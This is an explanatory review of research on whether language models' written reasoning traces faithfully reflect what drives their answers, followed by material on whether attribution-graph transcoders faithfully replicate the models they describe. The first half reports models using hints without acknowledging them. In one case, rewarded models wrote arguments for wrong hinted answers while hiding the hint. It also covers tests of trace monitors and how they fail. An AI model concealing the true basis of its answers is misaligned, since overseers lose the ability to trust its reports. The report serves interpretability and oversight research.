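Chen and colleagues suspected that the questions were too easy to make the models rely on their traces. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet further on hard mathematics and coding problems. This outcome-based training rewarded correct final answers, regardless of how the model reached them. At first, the model mentioned hints more often, with relative gains of 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. But according to Anthropic, the rate then levelled off despite much more training, at 28% on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 20% on GPQA (graduate-level science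 questions).

Two later studies also found that rewarding correct answers does not reliably improve traces. *RFEval* compared versions of two small models. The versions differed mainly in their later training, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) sometimes made the reasoning less faithful. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), models became more accurate without depending more on what they wrote. Training on a small set of expert traces worked better, as did adding one reward for traces that affect the answer and another for traces that contain enough information to reach it. But neither reward requires the model to mention a hint. The Saturn argument would score well on both because it affects the answer and leads a reader to the same conclusion.

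Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

Anthropic notes that hints are not a normal part of exam questions, that the study covered models from only two developers, and that none of the tasks was hard enough to require written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might be unable to keep what it was doing out of that reasoning.

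### Detecting a clue that the trace does not mention

METR, which evaluates AI models, tested this possibility in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It repeated the hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, and its results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Anthropic's within the margin of error. METR then made the clues harder, so that a model would have to work some of them out in writing.

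METR measured how hard each clue was by asking each model to interpret it without writing any reasoning, and recording the probability the model gave to the right answer. That probability was at least 99% for the three kinds of clue taken from Anthropic's study. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One, disguised as a note on a code change, gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

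METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, with hard math problems that have whole-number answers. For each model, METR kept only the problems that the model had failed all ten times it tried them. If the model then solved one with a clue in the prompt, it had almost certainly used the clue.

The results depended heavily on what METR counted as faithful. Its strict definition requires the model to acknowledge the clue in its trace, while its relaxed definition requires only that the trace show every major step in working the clue out. In an example METR invented, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23. This trace fails the strict test because the dream is a false account of where the numbers came from, but it passes the relaxed test because it shows exactly which calculation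 produced the answer.

Models were unreliable by the strict definition, even with complex clues. METR found only three plausible failures by the relaxed definition in 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning.

METR then tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could tell that a model had used a clue when given the mathematics problem, the trace and the answer, but not the original prompt. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and correctly cleared 96.2% of those with no clue. Even for clues that a model could understand in one pass, it caught 99% of the runs on average.

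A trace can reveal this much without an acknowledgment because solving a hard problem takes work that should be visible in the trace. If a model makes several failed attempts and then suddenly states the correct number, or gets it from a calculation unrelated to the problem, a careful reader can tell that the number came from somewhere else. An outside source is harder to detect when a bad argument can pass for a good one. A reader of the Saturn trace might spot the faulty step about flattening but would have no particular reason to suspect a colleague's remark.

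Some features of the test may have made detection easier. The runs with clues used problems that the model had always failed, while the runs without clues used problems that it had solved at least once in ten attempts. o3 saw the problems, so judging their difficulty could have helped it tell the runs apart. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, because without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. However, METR chose prompts for the final test to make clue use hard to detect.

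Even a detector this accurate would raise many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 traces relied on a clue. The detector would catch about 99 of them but would also flag about 3,800 of the other traces, so only about one flag in 40 would be correct. The results also may not carry over to newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model's behaviour is harder to detect from its traces.

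### Newer models and the choice of judge

A more recent hint test covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave them 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, with six types of hint that all pointed to a wrong answer. He counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the hinted one, which happened in 10,276 cases across the five types of hint that consisted of added text. (The sixth type only reordered the options, so it left no hint text to mention.)

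On average, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model explained almost none of the variation. The type of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Share of traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
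| Metadata contains the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorized access | 79.4% |

These rates are much higher than Chen and colleagues' figures, but they don't show that newer models are more faithful. Both studies tested R1, and Young measured 74.8% where Chen and colleagues measured 39%. He suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the version of R1 may have changed, and his judge applied a broader standard.

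The choice of judge affects the results even when the traces are identical. Young asked his main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. He also used a second method, which searched the traces for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. This second method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. The word search counts any mention of the professor, and a trace can easily include one without saying that the professor's opinion decided the answer. The choice of judge also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the second method, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%.

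Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress mentions of the hint in their final answers. The models may also be leaving out most of their reasoning, as short answers normally do. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the hints that the trace mentions.

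### Hints that act through the trace

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a trace unfaithful merely because it omits a hint, since the hint may still have shaped the written reasoning. In one of their examples, a model is asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, it writes that the path must be complete and correctly answers "closed". With metadata pointing to "open", it writes that the path must be unobstructed and concludes that it must be open. The trace doesn't mention the metadata, but the misleading word "unobstructed" leads to the hinted answer.

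The researchers first repeated the usual hint test on three small models, using three sets of questions and three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. In every combination, when the hint changed the answer, the trace failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then replaced each of these unfaithful traces with an ellipsis, leaving the hint in the prompt. If the answer changed again, they concluded that the trace had affected it.

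The results varied widely. Google's Gemma 3 4B switched to the professor's answer on 1,427 of 2,376 grade-school science questions, and in 1,181 of those cases (83%) its written reasoning did not mention the professor. Replacing that reasoning with an ellipsis changed 531 of these 1,181 answers (45%). The same edit changed none of Gemma's 83 answers on a set of yes-or-no questions, and one of 471 answers from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B on elementary science questions with metadata hints.

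An unchanged answer in this test doesn't prove that the trace had no effect. The hint is still in the prompt, so it may be enough to produce the answer without the trace, even if the trace would also have been enough without the hint. To separate the two routes, Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which changes the prompt and the trace independently:

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\right] \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\right]$$

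Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the prompt without the hint, and x<sub>h</sub> is the prompt with it. c is the trace written without the hint, and c<sub>h</sub> is the trace written with it. 𝔼 is the average over questions. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the change from adding the hint while keeping the original trace. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change from swapping in the trace written under the hint, with no hint in the prompt.

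In the Saturn example, suppose the model gives Saturn a probability of 0.05 when the colleague's remark is absent and the model's original argument for Jupiter is in place. Adding the remark but keeping that argument raises the probability to 0.15, so the direct effect is 0.10. Leaving the remark out and swapping in the argument about flattening, which never mentions the remark, raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.85, so the indirect effect is 0.80. The remark therefore influences the answer mostly through the written argument.

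For the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets for Llama 3 8B, but smaller on two for Gemma. Metadata mostly affected the answer directly, while black squares mostly affected it through the trace. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer so plainly that the model only has to justify it afterwards.

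They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B and on Qwen 3 32B, a reasoning model, and again found indirect effects in several settings. But for Qwen with metadata, the indirect effect was negative, meaning that the trace written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely. The hint seems to have acted directly there, against the influence of the written reasoning. This exception is serious because people most want to use the traces of reasoning models.

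Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many traces leave out the hint simply because they are incomplete. If so, a model that writes several traces for the same question should eventually mention it. They collected 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

In this formula, n is the number of traces that led to the hinted answer and c is the number of those that mention the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma's score rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16. With the metadata and black-squares hints, the small models' scores hardly rose.

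This evidence is weaker than the mediation analysis, since the score rises with k for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If 10 traces out of 100 mention it, the score is 0.10 for one trace but 0.84 for 16. Zaman and Srivastava reply that occasional, random mentions would make the score rise similarly for every kind of hint, whereas their curves differ sharply. But the curves could also differ because the model mentions some kinds of hint less often than others. If it almost never mentions metadata, 16 attempts won't raise the score much. Also, someone monitoring a model usually has only the one trace that led to the answer.

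In a sample of 100 traces, Zaman and Srivastava's judge found only 31% of the mentions that human readers had identified, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. They therefore repeated the ellipsis test on traces that contained no words from the hint, and got much the same results.

### The dispute over whether written reasoning explains

Zaman and Srivastava were responding in part to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed earlier studies and concluded that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. That paper estimates how often written reasoning is unfaithful, sets a standard for what counts as unfaithful, and draws a conclusion about how far people should rely on such reasoning.

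Barez and colleagues claim that traces are frequently unfaithful, meaning that they misrepresent how models reach their answers. Zaman and Srivastava reply that this view rests largely on hint tests, which measure only whether a trace mentions one particular influence. They have a good case against using those tests to estimate how often traces are unfaithful, because the measured rate varies with the hint, the judge and the definition. METR's two definitions gave very different results for the same runs. But a trace that omits the deciding influence still leaves out something important, even if researchers don't call it unfaithful.

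Barez and colleagues' standard is that a trace should reflect the model's underlying reasoning well enough to support responsible use. Zaman and Srivastava reply that any short account has to leave something out. That would justify omitting minor details more easily than omitting the hint, which takes only a few words to mention and, by the design of the test, changed the answer.

Mediation analysis provides the strongest evidence against the idea that traces are mere rationalizations. A rationalization written after the model had settled on its answer should not affect that answer, but many of the traces did. Like the Saturn argument, they could still mislead a reader. The trace about the electrical path may well have led the model to "open", yet anyone reading it would think the model had confused two meanings of the word and would not learn about the metadata.

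The two papers reach more similar practical conclusions than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that traces are useful for communication and monitoring, but want other methods to verify them. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful, and they also recommend combining traces with other tools. Their evidence weakens the claim that a trace is proven unfaithful when it leaves out a hint, but it does not weaken the case for verifying traces.

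None of these tests shows how the model used the text. The traces that Zaman and Srivastava print end by naming an option. If that last line stays in when a trace is swapped, the model could copy it, and the indirect effect would be large even if the model had ignored every step of the argument. Lanham and colleagues saw a similar problem with paraphrasing a whole trace, since its last sentences almost always state the answer. They therefore reworded only the beginning and let the model write the rest.

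The tests don't show how the model produced the text either. In the electrical example, the metadata may have determined the answer immediately, and the model then chose the word "unobstructed" to justify it. Or the metadata may have only made that word more likely, and the model then inferred "open" from "unobstructed". The text would be the same in both cases, and it would have the same effect when swapped into another prompt. Researchers would have to examine the forward passes that produced the text to tell the two cases apart.

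## Tests of whether the replacement model works like the original

An attribution graph is one way to examine those forward passes, but it describes the replacement model. How much it reveals about the original depends on how similar the two models are internally. Researchers have compared the models' outputs, their internal values and the effects of intervening on them. A replacement model can match the original well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

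### Output match

The most direct test is how often the replacement model, without error terms, predicts the same next token as the original. On short passages that Ameisen and colleagues took from the Pile, a public collection of text, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original about 50% of the time. Agreement rose with the number of features and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders.

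The researchers kept a passage only if the original model predicted its next token correctly but gave that token a probability below 80%. One passage describes students who will "work in her lab over the", and the next word is "summer". The filter removes tokens that almost any model would get right, such as the second half of a familiar name, so the 50% does not estimate agreement on ordinary text. If a replacement model agreed with the original on 95% of easy tokens and 50% of hard ones, and 60% of the tokens in ordinary text were easy, the two models would agree on 77% of ordinary text but only 50% of the tokens left after removing the easy ones.

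A mismatch doesn't reveal what went wrong. One layer may have been badly off, or small errors in many layers may have added up.

### Reconstruction and coverage

Reconstruction error measures each layer separately, with the original model's internal values as input. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had an average error of about 11.5%, normalized for the size of the outputs. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%, even though it used more than twice as many active features per token (235 versus 88). The case studies in Anthropic's companion paper examine Haiku, so they use the less accurate of the two CLTs.

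An average can also hide large errors on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for a program to search for passwords, using scrambled spelling and random capitals in much of the request. Haiku refused. In the graph, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The researchers could see the features that led to the refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

The completeness and replacement scores measure how much such errors matter to a particular output. The replacement scores of 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders come from graphs of a single patent-office phrase, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues also compared average scores over 260 passages. Switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT raised these averages more than any other improvement to the method,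 and adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

The two graphs for the patent-office phrase have nearly the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78), so path length could account for most of the gap in their replacement scores. If features supply those shares of the input at every step, and paths are as long as in the Copenhagen graphs, about 0.60 of a path's strength is left after the CLT's 2.3 steps and about 0.40 after the per-layer graph's 3.7 steps. These results are close to the real scores, though the calculation is rough because it combines figures from two prompts. A transcoder can therefore have a higher replacement score if its paths are shorter, whether or not the original model's paths are also short.

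### The right output by the wrong route

The local replacement model matches the original model exactly on the prompt it was built for, but any transcoder would achieve this, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism. Similarly, x² and x + 2 both give 4 when x is 2, so someone who sees only that case cannot tell which formula was used. The formulas give different results at x = 3, where the first gives 9 and the second gives 5.

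Testing on more inputs helps, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data could have learned a different function from the original model's and fail to match it on unfamiliar text. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of how this can happen. It is an informal note, and Olah asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

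The toy model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It handles each number x<sub>i</sub> separately:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first term handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made one list, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], appear repeatedly in the training data, in about 5% of cases. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which contributes

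$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where λ and b are learned numbers. This feature recognizes p and writes out p. The original model has nothing like it and treats p as it treats any other list. The transcoder gains because it can handle p with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity loss. Its ordinary features for the first three positions shifted so that they stayed inactive on p. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the product of the two determined whether such features formed.

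If λ = 1 and b = 2 (invented values), the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it correctly writes 1 in each of the first three positions. If the first number drops to 0.9, the original model returns 0.9, 1 and 1, but the feature's activation drops to 0.9, so it writes 0.9 in all three positions. This small change to the input exposes the wrong mechanism, which no comparison on p could have done.

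Olah's proposed remedy makes use of this. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original model, each output depends only on its own input, while in the transcoder with the extra feature, each of the first three outputs depends on all three inputs. Olah therefore added a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the two Jacobians. Comparing the full tables would be very expensive, so the penalty compares their effects on random vectors v, which on average comes to the same thing up to a constant:

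$$\|J_{MLP} - J_{T}\|_F^2 \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_v\left[\|J_{MLP}\,v - J_{T}\,v\|^2\right]$$

The extra feature disappeared, although the features for the three positions still differed a little from the ideal ones. Olah doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model. Superposition spreads each concept over neurons that also represent other concepts, which adds small entries to the Jacobian. A good transcoder should leave those entries out.

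Olah thinks that having to reproduce the model's state after every layer limits how much a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the model's. Similarly, a sorting program that had to match another program's memory after each step would probably have to use the same algorithm. But a CLT has more freedom than this comparison suggests, because one of its features can write to many layers and so supply the result of a later step directly, without the features in between.

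The sparsity loss gives such shortcuts a small penalty because it counts only the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a combined length of 3 rather than 9, by Pythagoras' theorem. The tanh function flattens the penalty further. Representing the intermediate steps would require more active features, each with its own penalty. Training therefore favours the shortcut whenever an early feature can predict the later results well enough.

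The chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that the CLT graph left out may exist in the original model. But Ameisen and colleagues did not establish that it does, and the per-layer transcoders could have introduced it.

### Disturbing both models

Two models can produce the same values through different mechanisms, so Ameisen and colleagues also intervened inside the models and compared the effects. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the original model, one at a time, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. The attribution graph's influence scores predicted these changes better than the direct edges to the output did, and the direct edges predicted them better than the features' activations did.

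The researchers used the same number of prompts to check how well the graphs predict the effect of one feature on another. When they switched off a source feature, the effect on later features had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship, so the graphs were fairly good at ranking these effects. Influence has no sign, so the researchers used the absolute size of each effect. The result therefore doesn't show whether the graphs correctly distinguish features that activate a target from features that suppress it.

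In their strictest test, which covered the local replacement model as a whole, the researchers made the same change to that model and to the original, then compared how the internal values of each moved. One layer later, the two movements had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalized squared difference of about 0.4. At a similarity of 0.8, 64% of the squared length of the original model's movement lies along the replacement model's movement, and the other 36% lies in directions that the replacement model did not reproduce.

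The discrepancies between the local replacement model and the original grew over later layers, gradually in the direction of the vectors' movements and drastically in the size of those movements. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause, because the original model rescales its vectors after a change while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old numbers. They also froze attention in both models, so the comparison leaves out any effect that a change would have had on attention patterns.

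Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test, although they did better on output match and reconstruction. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar directions and matched the size of the movements better after one layer, but errors then built up slightly faster in the largest of these transcoders.

These results limit how much we can rely on long paths in a graph. In the acronym graph, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond, many layers after the word enters the network. The local replacement model matches the original reasonably well over the next few layers, but much less well at that distance.

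### Why interventions in case studies usually succeed

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems to conflict with their case studies, where changing a group of features usually had the effect the graph predicted. The results differ partly because the case studies used easier tests.

Some of the predicted effects were almost certain to appear. Suppose feature A activates feature B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. If a researcher suppresses A while keeping attention frozen, the change reaches B through the same fixed numbers that produced the edge between them, so B will almost certainly drop. Ameisen and colleagues say that they get this effect "for free", and that only the later effects on C and the token test the graph. For example, when they reversed the "Digital" features in the acronym prompt, the drop in "say D_" was much less informative than the effects further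 along the path.

The researchers also had to decide where each intervention should end. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so they changed its contribution up to a chosen layer, held all MLP outputs fixed up to that point, and let the model run normally from there. Stopping too early would miss some of what the feature writes, while stopping too late would hold fixed the layers that should respond. For the "Analytics" features, they expected the effect to level off before layer 13 and then shrink. In the case studies, they typically tried different layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

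This choice makes the test lenient. Suppose an irrelevant feature has a 5% chance of appearing important at any given stopping point. With 17 stopping points to choose from, it would have a 58% chance of appearing important at one or more of them if the results were independent. Results for neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. The researchers could have avoided the problem by using the graph to pick the stopping point in advance. For their correlation of 0.72, they did use a fixed rule, ending each intervention two layers after the feature's own layer, though they call that choice arbitrary.

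The researchers could also choose how strongly to intervene. Setting features to zero often failed to change the model's answer, so they multiplied the features by negative numbers instead. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism and that a stronger intervention makes up for the missing part. But a stronger intervention may also put the model into a state that never occurs on ordinary text. Finally, they usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether the effects went in the right direction, although a graph makes far more precise predictions.

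In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a stricter design to study how Qwen-3 models extract facts from a conversation, decide whether to update a stored fact, and later use what they stored. For each task, the researchers identified the features that appeared most often across many graphs. They then switched off the top ten on a separate 30% of the examples and compared the effect with that of switching off random active features at the same layers and position.

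When the model with 4 billion parameters extracted a fact, switching off the ten chosen features changed the probability of its preferred token by 0.70 more than switching off ten random ones did. The effect therefore depended on which features were switched off. For the model with 0.6 billion parameters, the difference was 0.004, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a graph's features can fail this test. The smaller model may still have a mechanism for extracting facts, but one that is spread over more features or depends on attention, which the method leaves fixed.

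### Correct connections with wrong labels

None of these tests checks whether people have named the features correctly. Ameisen and colleagues report making many labelling mistakes even for addition, where they could plot a feature's response to every problem. They had labelled the feature for "6 + 9" as "sums ending in 5", and they had trouble telling apart features that represent a number's rough size with different precision. They also confused features that respond to only a few inputs with features that only seemed to because those inputs were common in the example texts.

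An intervention on one prompt would not have corrected the "6 + 9" mistake. On a problem whose operands end in 6 and 9, a detector of 6 + 9 and a detector of sums ending in 5 would both promote answers that end in 5, and suppressing either one would weaken those answers. The two should behave differently only on other problems, such as 7 + 8, where the detector of sums ending in 5 should be active and the other should not.

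The distinction matters because "6 + 9" describes an intermediate step, while "ends in 5" describes a result. A feature cannot detect a sum in one step from separate representations of the two numbers. Before the threshold, its response is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also respond positively to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although neither equals 5. Lookup-table features, such as "6 + 9", provide the intermediate step. The same constraint applies to neurons in the original model, so that model also needs an intermediate step, but not necessarily a lookup table.

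Ameisen and colleagues expect their labels for refusal features to be less reliable than their labels for addition features. They think a single label such as "harmful request" probably covers many features with different roles.

### Results from other laboratories

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reviewed their experience with the method in an article on Neuronpedia. They report that several groups wrote their own software and reproduced many of the original findings, mostly on much smaller models. The graphs generally made sense, but some parts were missing and nobody could interpret others. There were often too many error nodes to trace the important paths. The review is not fully independent, since Lindsey and Ameisen also led the original work at Anthropic.

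A replication is more informative when another method has already described the mechanism. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* looks for the same mechanism with a CLT of about 590,000 features.

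The CLT did have features relevant to the comparison, but the computation was split among them differently. One of the most influential features mainly promotes years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another contributes only when the starting year is between 06 and 14, and it promotes years from about 10 to 30. Lindsey and colleagues also mention a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which does not help find a later year.

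Many narrow features could together produce the same outputs as a few neurons with a moving dividing line. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably comes from how sparse transcoders learn to represent computation. The choice of features may also contribute, because Goodfire picked them from a graph of one prompt, with 11 as the starting year, while the earlier study combined many prompts. The disagreement doesn't prove the CLT wrong, since the neurons are also only one way to divide up the computation. But it shows that a reader of the graph could mistake a general comparison for a collection of special cases.

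Addition raises the same problem. Other researchers found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs of addition contain lookup-table features instead. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training encourages them to preserve information but not its arrangement. To find a rhyme for "bent", models also appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with others specific to "-ent". Lindsey and colleagues are unsure whether models really do this or the transcoder has split up a single rhyme feature.

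The same review found that a closer output match does not guarantee a more complete graph. The researchers trained GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while reconstruction error stayed almost the same. The average replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, possibly because training all the transcoders together allowed them to compensate for each other's errors. In another experiment, adding a direct linear connection to per-layer transcoders reduced their reconstruction error but did not improve GPT-2's replacement scores.

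### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Draye and colleagues report some of the highest coverage scores for open models, and Mao and colleagues report the highest output match. Set side by side, the figures seem to contradict one another:

| Source | Original model | Reconstruction error | Same top token | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | 11.5% | 50% | 0.61 (one prompt) | 0.80 (one prompt) |
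| Goodfire | GPT-2 Small | – | 59% | – | – |
| Lindsey and colleagues, before further training | GPT-2 | 22.6% | – | 0.72 | – |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | about 25% | – | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3 0.6B | – | 98.7% | – | – |

The CLTs that Draye and colleagues trained leave about twice as much of the MLP outputs unexplained as Anthropic's do, yet they have higher coverage scores. Their graphs may really be more complete, since the models are smaller and their computation may be simpler. The prompts could also explain the difference, but Draye and colleagues do not say which ones they used for these scores. One graph they print, for the phrase 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. Such a common, simple pattern may be much easier to cover than an arbitrary passage from the Pile.

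Lindsey and colleagues used 260 curated prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also happened to use 260 texts, but theirs were random passages that had passed their filter. GPT-2 produces an unusually large vector for the first token of any text, which distorts the scores, so Lindsey and colleagues put an extra token in front of each prompt and left it out of the calculation. Another group that skipped this step could get a different score for the same transcoder.

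The meaning of an output match also depends on whether the replacement model includes error terms. A 98.7% match would be remarkable without them, but almost meaningless if they were included. Goodfire's 59% and Anthropic's 50% are closer to each other, but they come from different models and texts. To find out which transcoder is best, researchers can't rely on these figures and have to run each transcoder on the same prompts with the same settings, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders.

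### Changing text and changing features

Researchers test both attribution graphs and reasoning traces by changing something and observing the effect, but they change different things. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in a written calculation, they edited part of the original model's input, so the result directly showed how that model responded to the edit. A feature exists only in the transcoder, so to suppress one in the original model, researchers have to convert it into a change in the MLP outputs, using the transcoder's decoder vectors. If the answer stays the same, the feature may not matter, or the transcoder may have captured too little of the mechanism.

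The two kinds of test share some weaknesses. A model can correct an error in its reasoning trace without writing the correction down, and when a feature is suppressed, inactive parts of the network can become active and dampen the effect. An edited trace may also be text that the model would never write, and setting a feature to minus five times its normal strength may put the network in a state it would never otherwise reach.

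Changing a feature can test a step inside a single forward pass, which editing the text cannot do. In the Saturn example, editing the written argument tests whether the answer depends on it. Suppressing the features for the colleague's remark, in the pass where the model first leaned towards Saturn, would test whether the remark caused it to do so. Both interventions could have large effects, and knowing one result would not let us predict the other.

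## Cases where both explanations were obtained

A reasoning trace and an attribution graph may differ only because they describe different things. The difference is a real disagreement only if three conditions hold. First, the trace must include a causal claim about a particular step, such as "this digit came from adding 6 and 9". Second, the graph must cover the forward pass that produced that step. Third, the two explanations must predict different results for some intervention, because otherwise no experiment could support one over the other.

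Suppose a reader interprets the Saturn trace to mean that the planet's flatness was the model's only reason for choosing it, but a graph of the token where the argument turned to Saturn leads back to the colleague's remark. If researchers suppressed the features for the remark in that forward pass, the model would still turn to Saturn according to this reading of the trace, but not according to the graph.

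If the reader takes the trace to mean only that flatness was one of the reasons, the same graph would reveal a serious omission rather than a contradiction. Other differences are only in the level of detail, with both explanations describing the same cause and the graph breaking it into smaller parts.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3+5+1=9).

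The attribution graph instead shows parallel paths, with most of the computation at the equals sign, where attention has gathered information about both numbers. One path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for adding such a number, which activates a lookup-table feature for 6 + 9. That feature then activates one for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. A third path has a level of precision between those of the other two.

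The paths meet in a feature for sums ending in 95. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be right to within five. The closest such number to the estimate of 92 is 95, and the next closest is 85. The model doesn't need to carry because it estimates the whole sum, not the tens digits.

The graph supports only part of the model's account. It supports the claim that 6 and 9 produced the final 5, but it contains no step that carries a 1, and the features on the size path respond to whole numbers of roughly the right size, not to the digits 3 and 5. Lindsey and colleagues traced the "95" that the model was explaining in the conversation, as well as the answer to the bare sum, and found the same kinds of features in both.

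To test whether the paths are separate, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of features at a time in the original model. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6, labelled "_6", weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the same tens digit as before and the last digit one would get by adding 9 to itself. Suppressing the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers weakened the size path without affecting the last-digit path.

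The result of suppressing the "_9" features fits less well. By the same reasoning, the model should have added 6 and 6 for the last digit and answered 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

Carrying also predicts 98, which is a further reason for caution. A model that carried but processed the 6 as a 9 would add 39 and 59 and get 98. A better intervention would replace the last digits with a pair that requires no carry, such as 1 and 2. The carrying method would then give 83 (31 + 52), while combining an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 3 would give 93.

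A result from another prompt comes closer to this test. Haiku had to complete the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, with the "1" already given. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for 6 + 9 is active here too. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that "995" had a probability of 98.6% before the researchers set this feature to −2 times its normal activation. Afterwards, "997" was the most likely completion at 55%, followed by "993" at 22%, and the six most likely completions all still began with "99". If the suppressed step had also supplied a carried 1, the model's answers should have shifted towards the 1980s. But other features in this graph directly promote recent years and the digits "99", and they could have kept the tens digit at 9.

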